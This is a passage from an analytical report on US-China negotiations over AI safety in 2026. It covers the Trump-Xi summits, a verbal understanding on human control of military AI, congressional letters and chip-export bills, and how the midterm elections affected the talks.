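Two days later, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind, CBS News reports. He also said he would rather not open up American AI to China.

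### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*).

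Trump's position was less clear. He told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Back at the White House on 20 November, he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would look like, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

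These statements don't necessarily conflict, because Trump could object to rules made by an international body and still accept an arrangement with China alone. But a guardrail that restricted American companies would be hard to reconcile with his promise in September not to slow down.

The public learned of the most specific result of the Shenzhen talks from Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

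The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes. Later he said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If a person ordered an operation and a drone then chose its own targets, the drone would break the first rule but not the second.

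The understanding covers more than the two countries' 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. With no agreed text, the two sides would have only their own accounts to rely on in a later dispute about what the leaders promised.

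### Since the summit

It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Korea Times had already taken the promised exchange to mean the leaders' own meeting. Trump and Xi did discuss AI, so the exchange took place in that loose sense, but a conversation between two leaders is a poor substitute for engineers comparing test results.

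The details of the incident channel were also unsettled when the leaders met in Shenzhen.

Military contacts have gone somewhat further. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a group that works to prevent unsafe encounters met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow because officials in the US administration disagree, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

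### What the legislators did

On 23 September, the day before the leaders met in Washington, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 Democratic colleagues wrote to Trump in support of the AI talks. They wanted a formal agreement with China on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier AI. They asked the negotiators to cover monitoring of models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical means of verifying any agreement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

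On the same day, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, held a news conference with Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim. Schumer accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race" and said he had to draw a hard line on chips. Warren wanted Congress to set AI export policy by law so that the administration and technology executives could not bargain it away. A White House spokesman replied that the administration had the strictest export controls in modern history and that the same Democrats had done nothing while Joe Biden was president (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

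Republicans also tried to restrict what the president could allow companies to sell to China. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block exports of advanced AI chips to China. Senator Tom Cotton, who organised the 2015 letter to Iran's leaders, introduced a bill to require location tracking on advanced chips, and the same House committee approved a similar one 42–0 in March. The Republican senators Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch introduced a bill with Schumer and Kim to press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Senate Republicans agreed to add the Cotton and Ricketts bills to the annual defence bill, but that bill was stuck until after the elections.

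| When in 2026 | Who | What they did | Kind of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Voted 42–2 to let Congress block chip exports | Legislated limit |
| March | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Voted 42–0 for chip tracking | Legislated limit |
| 23 September | Cantwell and 16 other senators | Asked for a formal, verifiable AI agreement | Public conditions |
| 23 September | Schumer | Demanded a hard line on chips | Public conditions |
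| 23 September | Warren | Said Congress should decide chip exports, not negotiators | Attack on negotiating over chips; call for a legislated limit |
| Late November | Representative Yassamin Ansari | Called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence | None of the five; a demand for domestic law |

The bills count as attempts to legislate limits because none had become law when the leaders met in September. The table omits cases where members stayed silent or advised the administration privately, since these left no public record, so it probably makes Congress look more outspoken than it was.

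None of these people objected to holding AI talks with China. Cantwell's group wrote to the president, offered support and did not say what they would do if he ignored them. In 2015, by contrast, Republican senators told Iran's leaders directly that a deal made without Congress might not last.

The letter gave Trump little to bargain with. Its 17 signatories were half the number needed to block a treaty, and Trump was not negotiating a treaty. He could set up a dialogue and an incident channel without any vote. Chinese negotiators therefore had no reason to accept verification to win these senators over.

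The letter may have been more useful as a signal that American support for an agreement would outlast Trump. The signers' support was informative because they had an electoral reason to call any deal with Xi weak, as their leader was already doing over chips. But they supported talks in general, so China could not tell from the letter whether they would vote for a particular text.

### More from China, fewer chips for China

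The Democrats' two demands are compatible, because a senator can want both countries to test their models more carefully and the United States to keep its lead in chips. But together they leave open what China would get in return for accepting verification.

Suppose strict verification would lose China 10 points by exposing secrets and gain it 7 by reducing accidents. China would refuse. If the United States added access to better chips worth 5 points to China, the deal would be worth 2 and China could accept. Without the chips, American negotiators would need to offer something else worth more than 3 points. They could offer a binding limit on American companies, which China might value because it would slow its main competitor. Trump ruled out such a limit in September, and the Democrats had rejected offering chips. These were two of the most obvious ways to compensate China for accepting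 verification.

This problem was hypothetical in 2026 because the governments kept export controls out of their AI discussions in New York. Some chips would also have been worth little in a bargain. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build its own supply. In the second quarter, H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

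China depends much more on chips it cannot buy directly. Miller (2026), in *المعركة التالية هي حرب الرقائق*, estimates that smuggled chips and foreign data centres full of Nvidia chips may together supply half or more of China's computing capacity. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department targeted the foreign data centres with a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

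The administration did roughly what Schumer had demanded, but there is no good evidence that it did so because of him. Officials who favoured chip sales were under pressure for reasons unrelated to what he had said in September.

Cotton's bill might help a future AI agreement, since location tracking is one of the less intrusive ways to verify compliance. But it would cover only American chips, and China might not want to buy chips that report their location. Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google argued that the bill would reinforce the perception that American products cannot be trusted. China also objected to this group of bills, saying they would disrupt the global chip supply chain.

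### How observers abroad read the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January. Several analysts thought this weakened Trump's negotiating position in Shenzhen. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump was now less able to deliver what he had promised. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei said that Trump had "desperately needed a win" after the election and that Xi had given him a stage. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected Democrats to push for strict controls on high-end chips, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Miller also counted the war with Iran and rising inflation among Trump's troubles, and thought each government was asking whether its bargaining position had improved.

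The result gave Xi a reason to offer less if he thought Trump could no longer deliver on a deal, but a reason to help Trump if he expected a less friendly successor. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero took the second view, calling Trump "Xi's best option". Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit said Beijing saw Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington.

Xi's conduct fits a mixture of the two. He gave Trump good publicity, which required little of China, but few new terms. He met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for another foreign leader, and publicly praised Trump's efforts. But the first accounts of the meeting did not include even a start date for tariff cuts that the two sides had already negotiated, and the leaders did not extend their trade truce beyond 10 January.

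None of these analysts speaks for the Chinese leadership. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University also expected the summit to leave the basic competition between the two countries unchanged. If he is right, the election matters less than the other analysts suggest.

Trump can plausibly deliver less on chips since the election, because a Democratic Congress may try to stop him from relaxing controls, with help from some Republicans. He needs no vote in Congress for an incident channel. He would need new legislation to oblige American companies to report incidents, and 17 Democratic senators have already asked for more monitoring of AI models. The election may therefore have increased what an American president could promise on incident reporting, if he wants to promise it.

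Democratic pressure to pause AI development could weaken the American position in the talks. In late November Representative Ansari wrote that Congress had to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to pause regardless of what China did, they would have less reason to offer anything in return. A single representative's post is unlikely to create that expectation, but it might form if a majority of the new House took the same position.

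When news of the planned AI talks came out in July, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). They based this on the administration's own interest in talking, so Democrats could not have prevented that conclusion by keeping quiet.

### Why the AI results were thin

Domestic opposition explains little of what happened in September. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, and the agreements didn't need a vote. The legislators who spoke about AI safety, including Cantwell's group, wanted a stronger agreement, but Trump rejected the idea.

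Trump's own views are a better explanation. In September, when no vote was pending, he said he would not slow down because the United States was ahead. This was probably more than a negotiating tactic, since his speech in Shenzhen two months later was still hostile to regulation.

Trump changed his tone on 20 November, when he announced joint guardrails. His party had just lost the midterms, voters in both parties had shown that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres, and a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. If domestic pressure affected the AI talks at all, it may have pushed him towards an agreement. It is equally possible that Xi persuaded him or that he wanted something to announce.

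China also publicly opposed a slowdown. When American technology leaders called for slower AI development for safety reasons, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering". That is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that China wanted to stop American progress, unless China hoped that only the Americans would stop. Since both governments publicly opposed slowing down, they probably would not have accepted a shared cap on training, regardless of what members of Congress said.

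Chinese officials wanted other things from the dialogue. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that on 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide. China Economic Net's commentary on the September agreement, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), argues that technology and trade barriers make innovation more expensive and leave less room for cooperation. China has also set up its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which grew from 29 members in July to 37, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*.

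China therefore wanted global rules, which Trump rejected, and lower technology barriers, which both parties in Congress were trying to raise. Opposition in Congress may have affected the negotiations over barriers. Even if Trump had wanted to trade better chips for Chinese safety commitments, China would have had to consider that Congress might block the sales. Lee described the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, as a likely red line for Beijing. But there is no sign that Trump tried such a trade, and he said after Shenzhen that he wanted only older chips to go to China.

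The administration was also divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling chips to China, and Bessent publicly complained in November that Lutnick's department was slow to restrict them. Guo thought the scandal at Nvidia had made AI safety talks less likely, because China saw an internal fight and did not know whom it could talk to. This uncertainty could have limited what officials achieved in Shenzhen, but the quarrel became public too late to explain the modest results in Washington. The best direct evidence that such disputes do harm concerns the military memorandum, which is not about AI.

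Trump also showed some restraint before Shenzhen. US media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits, and he told reporters that it would be unwise to "insult China just before you get there". The Commerce Department issued its data-centre rule on the same day. Beijing could have read the rule as a sign from within Trump's own government that he might not control American policy.

Comparing the three summits provides little evidence about whether Democrats should have spoken or kept quiet, because the election, the Nvidia scandal and the new chip rule had all changed the circumstances by November. The Cantwell letter came three days after Bessent and He had agreed on the dialogue, so it cannot have led to that agreement. Bessent mentioned two of the letter's subjects, testing before release and human control, in his speech on 10 November, but the senators may not have influenced him.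 Xi had his own reasons to raise human control, and American officials had talked about AI risks since before the Beijing summit.

Republicans will still control Congress in December, when Trump and Xi may agree in Miami on the content of their guardrails. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to summon officials to explain any agreement.
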